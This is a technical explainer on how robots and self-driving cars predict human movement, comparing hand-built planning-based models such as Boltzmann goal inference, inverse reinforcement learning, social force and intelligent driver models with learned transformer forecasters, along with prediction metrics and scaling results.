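# Hand-built and learned models of human behaviour in safety-critical robots

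## What a robot's model of people does

A human model is the part of a robot's software that estimates what a person nearby may do next. Self-driving cars use one to judge whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb. Industrial arms need one when a worker reaches into the same space, as do mobile robots in corridors and drones that fly close to people. These machines take time to stop or turn, so they must choose a motion before the person has shown where she is going, and they may hit her if the prediction is wrong.

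Designers build models of human behaviour in two main ways. For a hand-built model, they write down the structure themselves, for instance that people head for one of a few known places and walk around obstacles on the way. For a learned model, they train a large neural network to find regularities in recordings of people. Hand-built models are crude but easy to inspect. Learned models usually predict better in conditions like those in the recordings, but can make serious errors in other conditions.

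### From sensing to planning

Suppose a wheeled robot is carrying parts across a factory hall. A worker approaches from the left at 1.4 metres per second, a normal walking pace. She is 4.2 metres from the strip of floor that the robot is about to cross and is heading towards it, so at that pace she will reach it in three seconds.

The robot's software runs through the same chain of steps many times in those three seconds. Cameras and laser scanners take measurements. Perception software finds a person in them and joins her successive positions into a track. The human model takes the track, usually with a map of the hall and the tracks of other people, and computes where she may be over the next few seconds. The planner, the part that chooses the robot's own motion, compares possible motions with that prediction and picks one, and a controller turns it into wheel speeds. Then new measurements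 arrive and the chain starts again. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, write the prediction step as

$$p(\hat{s}_{t+1:t+T_f}) = f(o_{t-T_h:t})$$

Here $o$ stands for the observations of the last $T_h$ seconds, $\hat{s}$ for the person's possible positions over the next $T_f$ seconds, $p$ for the probabilities of those futures, and $f$ for the human model.

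Mistakes early in the chain carry through to the end. If the perception software confuses two workers who pass each other, the human model receives a track that neither worker walked. Most prediction benchmarks, the shared datasets on which researchers compare models, leave out this difficulty because, as Wang and colleagues point out, they supply clean, curated tracks.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how a robot can fail between detecting a person and planning its response. An Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash. At its approach speed of 45 miles per hour, a car covers about 113 metres in that time. But the system never correctly classified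 her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, and by the time it registered an imminent collision, the situation exceeded what its braking was designed to handle. Fortune (2019) quoted the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

Newer systems often merge steps of the chain into one network. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes a single decoder that predicts what other road users will do, draws the map, and generates the car's own trajectories and signals for checking them. These systems still do the same jobs, but engineers can no longer always inspect what passes from one job to the next.

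### What a planner can do with each form of prediction

The simplest prediction is a single path, which gives the worker's position at each moment of the next few seconds. The planner then looks for a motion that keeps the robot, say, a metre away from each of those positions at the matching time. This takes little computation, but a single path doesn't show how uncertain the prediction is. Suppose the worker may either walk straight across the robot's route to a door or turn off to a workbench before reaching the route. Wang and colleagues note that models with a single output tend to average such choices. For a driver who may turn right or go straight, these models predict a path halfway between the two. In the worker's case, the planner would then keep the robot away from a place where she will probably never go.

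A model can instead give probabilities over several paths, for example 0.7 for the door and 0.3 for the workbench, or spread probability over a grid of floor cells. The planner can then estimate the chance of a collision for each motion it considers and reject any motion for which that chance is above a limit. *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajcsy, 2022), a thesis with experiments on drones near walking people, illustrates this with a limit of 0.01. A lower limit makes the robot wait more often. The limit is meaningful only if the model is calibrated, which means that events it gives a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time. According to Wang and colleagues, current predictors often overstate uncertainty in familiar scenes and understate it in new or complicated ones.

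The most cautious form uses no probabilities. A reachable set contains every position the person could physically reach by a given time, and the planner keeps the robot out of all of it. If designers assume that the worker can move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, the set after one second is a disc with a radius of 3 metres and an area of about 28 square metres. After three seconds, the radius is 9 metres and the area about 254 square metres. As long as the speed limit holds, a robot outside the disc cannot collide with the worker, whatever her intentions are. But the disc soon covers the whole hall. In one of Bajcsy's comparisons, a robot that planned against the worst case had to leave the room. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) describes a pedestrian on a zebra crossing whose oversized set stops two approaching cars, and proposes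 using recorded behaviour to shrink such sets.

### The two kinds of model on the same scene

To build a planning-based predictor for the factory hall, designers list the places where workers go, here the door and the workbench. They also write a cost for each possible path, which rises with its length, its sharp turns and its closeness to obstacles. The model assumes that people tend to choose cheap paths, and it revises the probability of each goal as the worker moves. Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021), in *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, use a standard formula for the probability of a path $\xi$ with cost $C(\xi)$:

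$$P(\xi) \propto e^{-\beta C(\xi)}$$

The model confidence, β, is how closely the designers expect a person's actions to follow the model. At β = 0, every path is equally likely. If one path scores one unit better than another, it is about 2.7 times as likely at β = 1 and about 148 times as likely at β = 5.

A learned model predicts future positions from the same track and map, but no designer has specified the door as a goal. If workers in the recordings usually slowed down before turning to the workbench, the model can learn to associate slowing with turning. Sun and colleagues mention people's preferred distance from each other and their aversion to risk as influences that a network can represent but a designer would struggle to write down.

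Suppose the worker steps around a patch of spilled oil that is missing from the robot's map. To the planning-based predictor, her detour is an inefficient path with no purpose, so at a high β it has almost no probability. Bajcsy ran a similar test with a drone and a coffee spill, and separately showed a collision that resulted from confident, inaccurate predictions with β fixed at 20. The learned model may cope better if people in its recordings often walked around things for no visible reason. Otherwise it may do no better, and its designers have no list of assumptions to check for the fault.

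These two models are ends of a range. *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues, 2019) divides planning-based predictors into forward planning, where designers set the costs, and inverse planning, where an algorithm estimates them from observed behaviour. Sun and colleagues' predictor uses inverse planning. Its cost is a weighted sum of features such as speed, acceleration and distance to other vehicles. The researchers chose the features and fitted the weights to driving data. The predictor still counts as hand-built because the data adjust only a few numbers inside a structure that people wrote. A simpler hand-built model leaves out goals and extends the person's present velocity. Some neural networks also include a little structure, for instance by first choosing among candidate goal points and then drawing a path to the chosen one.

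### Capacity, assumptions and unfamiliar behaviour

Capacity is the range of patterns that a model can represent. A large network's high capacity lets it fit fine detail in human behaviour, but also coincidences. Sun and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts braking only once the brake lights are on, because brake lights go with braking in nearly every recording. A planning-based predictor predicts braking earlier because it models drivers as trying to avoid collisions. If the road ahead is blocked, the best path for them includes braking.

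That predictor succeeds because of its built-in assumptions, also called inductive bias, which still apply in situations where nobody has recorded data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) makes this argument for a "theory of mind" model of a partner in a cooking game. The model picks a task, such as delivering soup, and then moves to carry it out. With reasonable settings, it should behave sensibly in any state of the game. The drawback is that more data won't correct a wrong assumption, so somebody has to rewrite the model.

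Distribution shift occurs when a model is used in conditions that differ from those it was trained in. The inputs may change, as when a factory rearranges its shelves. The link between input and behaviour may also change. For example, after a new one-way rule, a worker in the same spot may walk somewhere else. More recordings from before the change do not help in either case.

Tail events are behaviours so rare that they hardly affect a model's average score, such as a worker sprinting across the hall during a fire alarm. An uncaptured case is behaviour to which the model assigns no probability, or far too little. The sprint is an uncaptured case for a model that contains only walking speeds, but not for one that gives sprinting a small, realistic probability. Uncaptured cases can also be common. People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, but the Uber system did not account for them.

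### Measuring a prediction

The usual score is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the predicted positions $\hat{s}_t$ and the actual positions $s_t$ over $T$ time steps. The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step.

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{s}_t - s_t\rVert \qquad \mathrm{FDE} = \lVert \hat{s}_T - s_T\rVert$$

If the model predicts that the worker will walk to the door but she turns towards the workbench, the prediction might be off by 0, 0.5, 1.2 and 2.3 metres after one, two, three and four seconds. The ADE is then 1.0 metre and the FDE 2.3 metres. Neither score depends on the direction of the error, so a metre of error towards the robot counts the same as a metre away from it.

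When a model predicts several paths, researchers often score only the one closest to the true path, using metrics called minADE and minFDE. A model can do very well on these while giving the correct path a probability of 0.01, so low that a planner may well ignore that path. Averaging the error over all predicted paths is also flawed because, as Rudenko and colleagues observe, it favours predictions concentrated on a single point and so rewards models whose predictions show little uncertainty.

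Likelihood deals with this more directly. It is the probability the model assigned to what the person then did, and researchers usually report its negative logarithm, so lower is better. A path with a probability of 0.7 scores 0.36 and one with 0.01 scores 4.6. If the model gave the path zero probability, the score is infinite. A single case the model fails to capture can therefore ruin an otherwise good likelihood score, whereas the same case might add a few centimetres to an ADE.

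All these scores normally come from open-loop tests, in which the model predicts how a recording continues and the robot's actions cannot change what happens. In a closed-loop test, the robot acts on its predictions, and real or simulated people respond. For example, the worker may walk on if she sees the robot slow down, but stop if it keeps going. Testers then count collisions and completed routes. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites earlier work by Dauner and colleagues in which open-loop trajectory scores did not predict closed-loop driving performance, partly because small errors build up and partly because recorded road users do not react. Closed-loop simulation also has a weakness, because the simulated pedestrians move according to a human model that may itself be inaccurate.

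### Safety against getting the task done

A low average error can hide the few errors that injure someone. *SAIL* (2026) reports that PGP, a learned predictor from 2021, has an average minFDE of 2.52 metres over all samples on the driving dataset nuScenes, but 21.92 metres on its worst 1%. Eliminating all the error in that 1% would lower the overall average by only about 0.22 metres, so a team working to lower the average has little reason to start there.

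Large errors are not always the dangerous ones either. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) compared displacement error and other scores for planned driving paths with people's judgements of which paths created an additional threat. Poor scores did not reliably identify the threatening paths. In *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, Markkula and Dogar (2022) argue that a model should be most accurate where its accuracy most affects the outcome. A robot that hands objects to a person needs a good model of arm movements, while one that makes tea alongside her may not. In their driving example, a model in which the car ahead never brakes hard or reacts late could fit ordinary traffic well and still result in a robot car that is not cautious enough.

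A robot that allows for everything people might do cannot do its work. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes the freezing robot problem, in which overly conservative predictions for several people can together rule out every path, so the robot stops. People make room for one another, and a planner that leaves this out may find no way through a crowd even if it predicts each person's path exactly. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) adds that the problem begins well before the robot stops, as when a self-driving car creeps across an intersection, and that it also affects factory robots and robots that help people dress.

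Bajcsy's drone made large detours around the pedestrian when β was low, but held its course and came dangerously close when β was high. When the software estimated β from the pedestrian's movements, the drone passed with a slight deviation.

How much caution is justified depends on the machine. Cars are heavy and fast, so they can do more harm than a small indoor robot. Most of the published evidence also comes from cars. Wang and colleagues attribute this to large public datasets and to roads, which have lanes, rules and a consistent task, whereas homes and factories differ in layout and robots differ in shape and sensors. Results from driving may not fully apply to a robot in a kitchen, where there are fewer such rules and less data. Lanes and traffic rules make a driver's goals fairly easy to write down, which probably helps hand-built models, and large driving datasets help learned ones.

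## Building a model from a few hypotheses

A planning-based predictor works from a short list of hypotheses about what a person is trying to do, such as walking to the door or to the workbench. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) built one for a small drone that shares a room with a walking person. Such a model needs only a few places where people often go, a walking speed, a formula for the value of each step, and the model confidence β.

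### From goals to a prediction

The designers first list the goals a person might have. For someone walking, these are points on the floor, and for a driver at a roundabout, they could be the exits. A hypothesis can also describe how a person moves, such as whether a driver is distracted, cautious or aggressive.

They then write down what people value. The value Q of an action counts what the action costs now and what the best continuation will cost, with a minus sign so that higher is better. In Fisac and colleagues' model the only cost is distance:

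$$Q(x, u; g) = -\lVert u\rVert - \lVert x + u - g\rVert$$

Here $x$ is the person's position, $u$ her next step and $g$ the goal. If the goal is a door 10 metres away, a one-metre step straight towards it has a value of −10, because she walks one metre and has nine left. A one-metre step sideways has a value of −11.05, and a one-metre step directly away from the door has a value of −12.

The Boltzmann rule turns these values into probabilities:

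$$P(u \mid x, g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u;g)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u';g)}}$$

The sum covers every action the person could take, so the probabilities add up to one. At β = 10, the step towards the door is about 36,000 times as likely as the sideways step. This version uses the same idea as the formula for whole paths, $P(\xi) \propto e^{-\beta C(\xi)}$, but the person makes a new choice at every step.

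As she moves, the software revises its belief $b(g)$, the probability it gives to each goal, by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{\text{new}}(g) = \frac{P(u \mid x, g)\, b(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(u \mid x, g')\, b(g')}$$

Suppose the door and the workbench each start with a probability of 50%. If the worker takes a step that is three times as likely for someone going to the door as for someone going to the workbench, the door's probability rises to 75% and the workbench's falls to 25%.

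The last job is to project the motion forward. The software starts from her present position, divides the probability among the possible steps, moves each share to where that step leads, and repeats this from every new position:

$$P(x_{t+1}) = \sum_{x_t,\,u_t} P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, u_t)\, P(u_t \mid x_t)\, P(x_t)$$

It does this for each goal and adds up the results, weighting each by the probability it assigns to that goal. The planner receives a probability for each patch of floor at each future moment.

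### Fitting the weights

A model based on distance alone is crude, because workers may also keep away from forklifts or avoid sharp turns. Designers who add these features must decide how much weight to give each one. Inverse reinforcement learning, a form of inverse planning, estimates the weights from recordings of people's behaviour.

Suppose there are two ways from the machines to the door. The direct way is 10 metres long, and 4 of those metres run beside a forklift lane. The other way is 12 metres long and stays clear of the lane. In the recordings, workers choose the longer way 80% of the time, so on average they walk 0.8 metres beside the lane. The designers set the cost of a path to its length plus a weight $w$ for each metre beside the lane, with β = 1. At $w = 0$, the model expects workers to choose the direct way 88% of the time and to walk 3.5 metres beside the lane on average.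 That is too much, so the algorithm raises $w$. At $w = 0.85$ the expected distance has fallen to 0.8 metres, and the algorithm stops. With many features, the same correction applies to each weight:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[f] - f_{\text{data}}\right)$$

The symbol $f$ stands for the amount of a feature along a path, and α sets the size of each correction.

More than one model can match these averages. If all the weights are zero, every path is equally good and any behaviour counts as optimal. Many different mixtures of paths also have the same averages. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) resolved this by choosing the distribution that has the right averages and otherwise spreads probability as evenly as possible. This avoids adding any preference that the recordings do not require. Bajcsy works through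 the derivation, which yields the exponential formula for whole paths. The result justifies the Boltzmann rule on grounds other than convenience, provided that the chosen features are the ones that matter. However, the method cannot separate β from the weights, since doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling β.

Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose cars had recorded more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns, and fitted the weights to about 1,850 trips. They then gave the model the start and destination of 7,403 other trips. The route it rated most likely shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that always picked the fastest route. The fitted model could also infer a likely destination from the first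 part of a trip, using Bayes' rule as in the factory hall.

### A walker with an unlisted goal

A small calculation shows that such a model can be both certain and wrong. A person in an open hall can walk along any of eight headings, 45° apart. The model lists two distant goals, at 0° and 90°, and gives each a starting probability of 50%. Q is the cosine of the angle between the person's heading and the direction of the goal. For a distant goal, this is the progress she makes per metre walked, so it ranks steps in the same order as the distance formula. β is 10, the value Fisac and colleagues chose for a robot with fixed high confidence in its model.

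For someone walking to either goal, the Boltzmann rule gives these probabilities:

| Angle between heading and goal | Q | $e^{10Q}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 22,026 | 90.3% |
| 45°, each side | 0.707 | 1,177 | 4.8% |
| 90°, each side | 0 | 1 | 0.004% |
| 135°, each side | −0.707 | 0.00085 | 0.0000035% |
| 180° | −1 | 0.000045 | 0.0000002% |

Now the person sets off at −45°, towards a drinks machine that is not on the list of goals. Her heading is 45° away from the goal at 0° and 135° away from the goal at 90°. The probability of her step is 4.8% if she is going to the goal at 0°, and 0.0000035% if she is going to the goal at 90°. The ratio is $e^{14.1}$, so after one step the model's odds are about 1.4 million to 1 that she is going to the goal at 0°.

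The model therefore assigns a probability of 90% to her next step being at 0° and only 5% to her true heading of −45°. Walking at 1.4 metres per second, she covers 2.8 metres along the −45° line in two seconds. The most likely position under the model is 2.8 metres along the 0° line, 2.1 metres from where she is. If the projection moves in half-second steps, it assigns a probability of only about 0.04% to her being within a metre of her true position. A planner that accepts collision risks below 1% could send the robot straight through that part of the hall.

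Watching her for longer does not help. Every further step at −45° multiplies the odds by 1.4 million again.

This happens because Bayes' rule only compares the listed hypotheses with one another. Before she moved, the two hypotheses together gave her step a probability of 2.4%. That low figure was a sign of trouble, but Bayes' rule divides by it, so it does not appear in the updated belief. Over many steps, the belief settles on the hypothesis that gives the observed behaviour the highest probability, even if that probability is tiny. Bajcsy makes the general point that if nothing on the list can explain what a person does, no amount of updating will lead to a correct model.

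A belief split between goals doesn't guarantee cautious predictions either. If the person had walked at −135°, her heading would have been 135° away from both goals, so the belief would have stayed at 50% for each. The model would still have given her true heading a chance of about one in 29 million.

### Simpler rules of motion

Some hand-built models do without a list of goals, or take the goal as given and describe how a person moves towards it.

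The constant velocity model assumes that a person keeps her present speed and direction, so that her position after a time $\Delta t$ is

$$x(t + \Delta t) = x(t) + v(t)\,\Delta t$$

A constant-velocity model would have predicted the walk to the drinks machine exactly, because it makes no assumptions about where the person is going. It fails when someone turns or stops, and its error then grows the further ahead it predicts. Researchers often use it as the baseline that other predictors should beat.

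The social force model treats a pedestrian like a particle that a goal attracts and that other people repel. Her acceleration is

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{v_i^0 e_i - v_i}{\tau} + \sum_j A\, e^{(r_{ij} - d_{ij})/B}\, n_{ij}$$

In the first term, $e_i$ is the direction of her goal, $v_i^0$ is her preferred walking speed and τ is the time she takes to adjust. If she has slowed to 1.0 metre per second, prefers 1.4 and has a τ of half a second, this term accelerates her by 0.8 metres per second every second. The second term pushes her away from each other person $j$, along the direction $n_{ij}$. The push grows as the distance $d_{ij}$ shrinks towards $r_{ij}$, the sum of the two people's radii, and the constants $A$ and $B$ set its strength and range. Walls and machines repel her in the same way. The model represents people making room for one another, which the two-goal model above leaves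 out, but someone still has to supply her goal.

For cars in a lane, the intelligent driver model computes acceleration from the driver's speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the car ahead and the speed difference $\Delta v$ at which the gap is closing:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

The driver speeds up towards a preferred speed $v_0$ unless the gap to the car ahead is too small compared with the desired gap $s^*$. The desired gap is the sum of a minimum distance $s_0$, the distance covered in a time headway $T$, and an extra margin when the driver is closing in. The constants $a$ and $b$ are the driver's usual acceleration and comfortable braking. Take a driver at 20 metres per second who prefers 30, follows 40 metres behind another car, and has $s_0$ = 2 metres, $T$ = 1.5 seconds,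 $a$ = 1 and $b$ = 2 metres per second squared. If both cars travel at the same speed, the driver accelerates very slightly. If the car ahead slows to 15 metres per second, the rule predicts braking at about 2 metres per second squared.

Designers can combine these rules with a planning-based predictor. Sun and colleagues' driving model includes a penalty that rises with the squared distance between a car's position and the position the intelligent driver model would give it.

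### What a small model does well

A hand-built model needs little data. Designers can set up the two-goal walker model without any recordings, and the taxi model needed weights for only 22 road features, even though its network had more than 300,000 road segments.

An engineer can also inspect its assumptions. In the taxi model, the engineer can read the penalty, in seconds of travel time, for each kind of turn, and can object if a left turn has a smaller penalty than going straight. After a failure, the engineer can look for the line of the model that produced it. In the drinks-machine example, that is clearly the list of goals.

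The costs are tied to features of a place, such as the distance to a wall, so they carry over to places where nobody has made recordings. If the factory moves its shelves, the designers update the map and the planning algorithm computes new paths with the same costs. Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009) designed the pedestrian model in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* to carry over both to rooms that had changed and to entirely different ones. The benefit depends on people wanting the same things in the new place.

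### Missing goals and wrong preferences

Adding the missing goal fixes the model, even if its starting probability is small. Suppose the designers of the two-goal model add the drinks machine with a probability of 1%. Someone going there is 18.7 times as likely to take a step at −45° as someone going to the goal at 0°. The probability of the drinks machine therefore rises to 27% after one such step, 88% after two and 99% after three. Designers who do not know where people might go could place several low-probability goals around the edge of the hall, but the predictions would be less sharp at first and take longer to compute.

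No list of places covers everything people do. Fisac and colleagues mention people with no destination, such as someone searching for a mislaid object or pacing while on the phone. For such cases they had the robot estimate β from the person's movements, so that it can detect when its model no longer fits and spread out its predictions.

They also asked people to walk to two listed goals and then back to the start, which was not on the list. With β fixed at 10, the predictions stayed confident on the way back. But in simulated flights around these recorded walks, a drone using that model kept about the same minimum distance from people as drones using more cautious predictions. Whether a wrong prediction brings the robot close to someone depends on where the robot is going.

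Modelled preferences can have a wrong weight or lack a feature. More recordings and another round of fitting will correct a wrong weight, but they cannot add a missing feature. Sun and colleagues suggest that drivers may worry more about hitting something in front than about a collision from the side. A model whose only relevant feature is the distance to other cars cannot represent that difference, whatever the feature's weight. The designers would have to notice the pattern in the model's errors and then split the feature in two.

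A rule can also be too rigid. In the same study, the predictor had to keep each car to a reference path, a line along the road that the car was supposed to follow. Some recordings came with the wrong line, and the predictor followed it anyway. Penalizing departures from the line instead of forbidding them would let the model give some probability to a driver who ignores it. The predictor also produced some unnatural movements, either because important features were missing or because the search for the best path had stopped at a poor one. These two faults look alike in the predicted movements, although fixing the first takes a new feature and fixing the second takes a better search.

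### Choices under risk

Under the Boltzmann rule, the action with the highest value is always the most likely. Lowering β brings the probabilities of the other actions closer to that of the best one, but can at most make them equal. This is a problem when people regularly prefer an option that is worse on average, as they often do when an outcome is uncertain.

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) created such a case with a cup-stacking task in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*. A person and a robot arm could build a stable tower worth 20 points, or an unstable one worth 105 points if it stood and nothing if it collapsed, which happened 80% of the time. The unstable tower is worth 21 points on average, so the Boltzmann rule gives it a probability of at least 50% at any β. According to a Stanford AI Lab summary, people in the preliminary studies preferred the stable tower 84% of the time.

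The researchers' risk-aware model keeps the Boltzmann rule but changes the values that go into it. It borrows from cumulative prospect theory, an account in behavioural economics of how people judge gambles. A reward $R$ counts as

$$v(R) = \begin{cases} R^{a} & \text{if } R \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-R)^{b} & \text{if } R < 0 \end{cases}$$

With $a$ and $b$ below 1, a large reward or loss counts for less than its face value suggests. With λ above 1, losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. The model also distorts probabilities:

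$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

For example, if γ is 0.6, a 5% chance gets a weight of about 0.13, so the person acts as though the outcome were more than twice as likely as it is.

For the towers, changing the rewards is enough to make the stable one the better choice. With $a = 0.8$ and undistorted probabilities, the stable tower is worth $20^{0.8} = 11.0$ and the unstable one $0.2 \times 105^{0.8} = 8.3$. At β = 0.6, the Boltzmann rule gives the stable tower a probability of 84%. Since $a$ and β were free to vary, matching a single percentage is weak evidence for the model. The comparison in Kwon and colleagues' online tower study has a similar weakness, because they scored both models on the same answers they had used to fit them. That favours the model with more free parameters, and Kwon and colleagues warn of overfitting when data are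 scarce.

In a further test of the model, ten people built towers with a working robot arm and chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. When the robot used the ordinary model, it often reached for the cup the person wanted. With the risk-aware model, the teams finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance, which suggests that the better prediction was useful in practice, though the sample was very small.

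In another experiment, 30 people imagined driving towards a yellow light, with a $500 fine for running a red one and a charge for returning a rental car late. Most chose to stop even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red before they got through, although driving on was the better bet. When one option was clearly better than the other, people chose it 93% of the time. The correction therefore matters mainly when the options are close in value.

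A self-driving car waiting to turn left across traffic would be in danger if it expected an oncoming driver to stop when that driver was about to speed up. The risk-aware model can represent such a driver, but Kwon and colleagues showed this only with simulated choices. The people in their studies were too cautious instead. The model also requires the robot to know the rewards and probabilities the person faces. A robot can learn from earlier trials how often a tower collapses, but it has no similar record of how much being late matters to a stranger in another car.

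### Many similar paths

The Boltzmann rule comes from a theory of choice among separate options, in which the probability of an option is its desirability divided by the total desirability of all of them. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) points out that paths through a room are not separate. Suppose a person can pass a pillar on the left or on the right, and both ways are equally good. The rule gives each 50%. If the designers then add two more paths on the right that barely differ from the existing one, the rule gives each of the four paths 25%, so the probability of passing on the left halves even though neither the room nor the person has changed.

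This imbalance is common in real spaces. A wide passage contains many more slightly different paths than a narrow gap between two machines does, so a predictor that counts each path separately will tend to underestimate how often people take the gap.

The LESS model repairs this by dividing the weight of each path by the number of paths similar to it:

$$p(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\int s(\xi, \bar{\xi})\, d\bar{\xi}}$$

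$R$ is the reward of a path, the negative of its cost. The similarity $s$ is highest when two paths have the same features, such as distance from an obstacle, and decreases as their features differ more. In the pillar example, the path on the left keeps its full weight and each of the three on the right counts for a third, so the probability of passing on the left returns to 50%.

Bobu and colleagues tested which rule describes people better by showing 80 online participants routes across a grid. One group had one good route on the left and one on the right, and 47.5% chose the left. The other group had one on the left and three similar ones on the right. From the first group's choices, the Boltzmann rule predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%, much closer to the LESS prediction, but it comes from only 37 people choosing on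 a screen. Both models also predicted equal use of the three routes on the right, whereas people slightly favoured one of them.

Similar paths also affect the fitting of weights. Inverse reinforcement learning with the Boltzmann rule learns too little from a demonstrated path that has many near copies and too much from an isolated one. In a further study, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for example to show it that the mug should stay away from a laptop. The software can only compare a demonstration with a sample of the alternatives, so the researchers checked whether different samples led to the same conclusion. On the laptop task, with one demonstration and up to 100 sampled paths, LESS gave more consistent results than the Boltzmann rule. With all 12 demonstrations combined, the Boltzmann rule was more consistent. Nobody knew the participants' true preferences, so the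 study could not determine which conclusions were correct.

The step-by-step version of the rule treats similar paths in yet another way. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch and then divide. If a person chooses at each junction, the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. If the person chooses among whole routes, each gets a third. Ziebart and colleagues considered the step-by-step result a fault, because equally good routes should be equally likely. On the taxi data, the whole-route version predicted slightly better, matching 78.8% of the distance, compared with 77.3% for the step-by-step version. But if the two routes that divide late are nearly the same, the step-by-step split is close to what LESS would predict.

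The right answer depends on whether people see the routes as different. Designers have to give the robot this information through the features it uses to measure similarity, so LESS adds one more list that may be incomplete.

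## Training a large neural network on recorded behaviour

The designers of a learned model choose its inputs, the form of its output and a score for wrong predictions, instead of listing goals and features. An algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, which are millions of numbers, to improve the score on recordings. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo model of this kind that predicts a vehicle's own path and how the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around it will move.

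### From a traffic scene to predicted movements

The model's input covers the last five seconds. It contains the position, heading, speed and size of nearby road users, the states of the traffic lights, and the shape of the road as a set of short line segments. The model uses this to predict the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once.

The network is a transformer, the design behind large language models. Its first half, the encoder, represents each element of the scene as a list of numbers. It then repeatedly updates each list with a weighted mix of the others, an operation called attention. Training determines how the network sets these weights. The numbers for a pedestrian at a crossing can therefore come to reflect an approaching car.

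The second half, the decoder, predicts movement in steps of half a second. At each step it gives a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary, much as a language model does for the next word, but each token stands for a change in movement. If the worker in the factory hall is covering 0.7 metres every half second, one token means that she covers another 0.7 metres in the same direction, and another means that she covers 0.1 metres less. The vocabulary can be small. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Modules Generalize?*, trained smaller models of this type with 169 tokens, which combine 13 possible changes along one axis with 13 along the other. Their models made larger errors with a vocabulary of 2,048 movement fragments taken from recordings.

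The probability of a whole future is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(A_1,\dots,A_T \mid S) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{m=1}^{M} p(a_t^m \mid A_{<t}, S)$$

Here $S$ is the scene, $a_t^m$ is the token of road user $m$ at step $t$, and $A_{<t}$ is the set of all road users' tokens at earlier steps. Because each token depends on what all eight road users did before, the model can represent a driver slowing down for a pedestrian who stepped out half a second earlier. Within a single step, it treats the road users as independent.

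To make a prediction, the software draws a token for each road user, adds it to the history and repeats this 22 times. Each run produces one possible future. In their evaluation, Baniodeh and colleagues generated 64 futures and grouped them into 12 representative paths, each with a probability.

Training uses the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log-likelihood added up over all the tokens:

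$$L = -\sum_{t,m} \ln p(a_t^m \mid A_{<t}, S)$$

In this formula, $a_t^m$ is the token that matches what the person in the recording did. A probability of 0.5 for that token adds 0.69 to the loss. The algorithm calculates how each parameter affects the loss and adjusts each one slightly to reduce the loss. Throughout training, the decoder receives the true earlier tokens instead of its own predictions.

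### Gains from data and computing power

The recordings came from human safety drivers, who covered 5.6 million miles in 447,000 hours. Baniodeh and colleagues cut them into 30-second segments and took 541 million overlapping examples from these segments. They then trained 84 models with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters, using seven amounts of computing power.

The best loss at each budget $C$ fitted a power law plus a constant:

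$$L(C) = aC^{b} + L_\infty$$

The exponent $b$ is negative, so the first term shrinks by the same proportion each time the computing budget grows tenfold. If one tenfold increase removes a fifth of that term, the next removes a fifth of what is left, so each further reduction of the same size needs more computing power. No amount of computing power removes $L_\infty$. It may reflect how unpredictable people are, but it may also come from limited data, the overlap between examples or the basic inputs, and the researchers do not settle the question.

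Making good use of a larger computing budget requires both a larger model and more data. The best model size rose with the 0.63 power of the budget, and the best number of examples with the 0.44 power. With ten times the budget, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and is trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. Baniodeh and colleagues describe this as model size growing 1.5 times as fast as the data, which is roughly the ratio of the two exponents.

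For the same amount of training compute, the best driving model has about one-fiftieth as many parameters as the best language model, so it needs far more examples for its size. The researchers suspect that this is partly because most driving is uneventful, and a network has to train on a lot of it before it reaches examples of less common behaviour.

A larger network trained on too little data can memorise its examples. In the smaller study, *Do LLM Modules Generalize?*, a model with 11.6 million parameters trained on a tenth of the data had a loss of 1.52 on the training examples but 1.64 on new ones. The smallest model, with 0.8 million parameters, had a loss of 1.72 on both. Even on the largest training set, going from 5.3 to 11.6 million parameters lowered the loss on the training examples but not on new ones.

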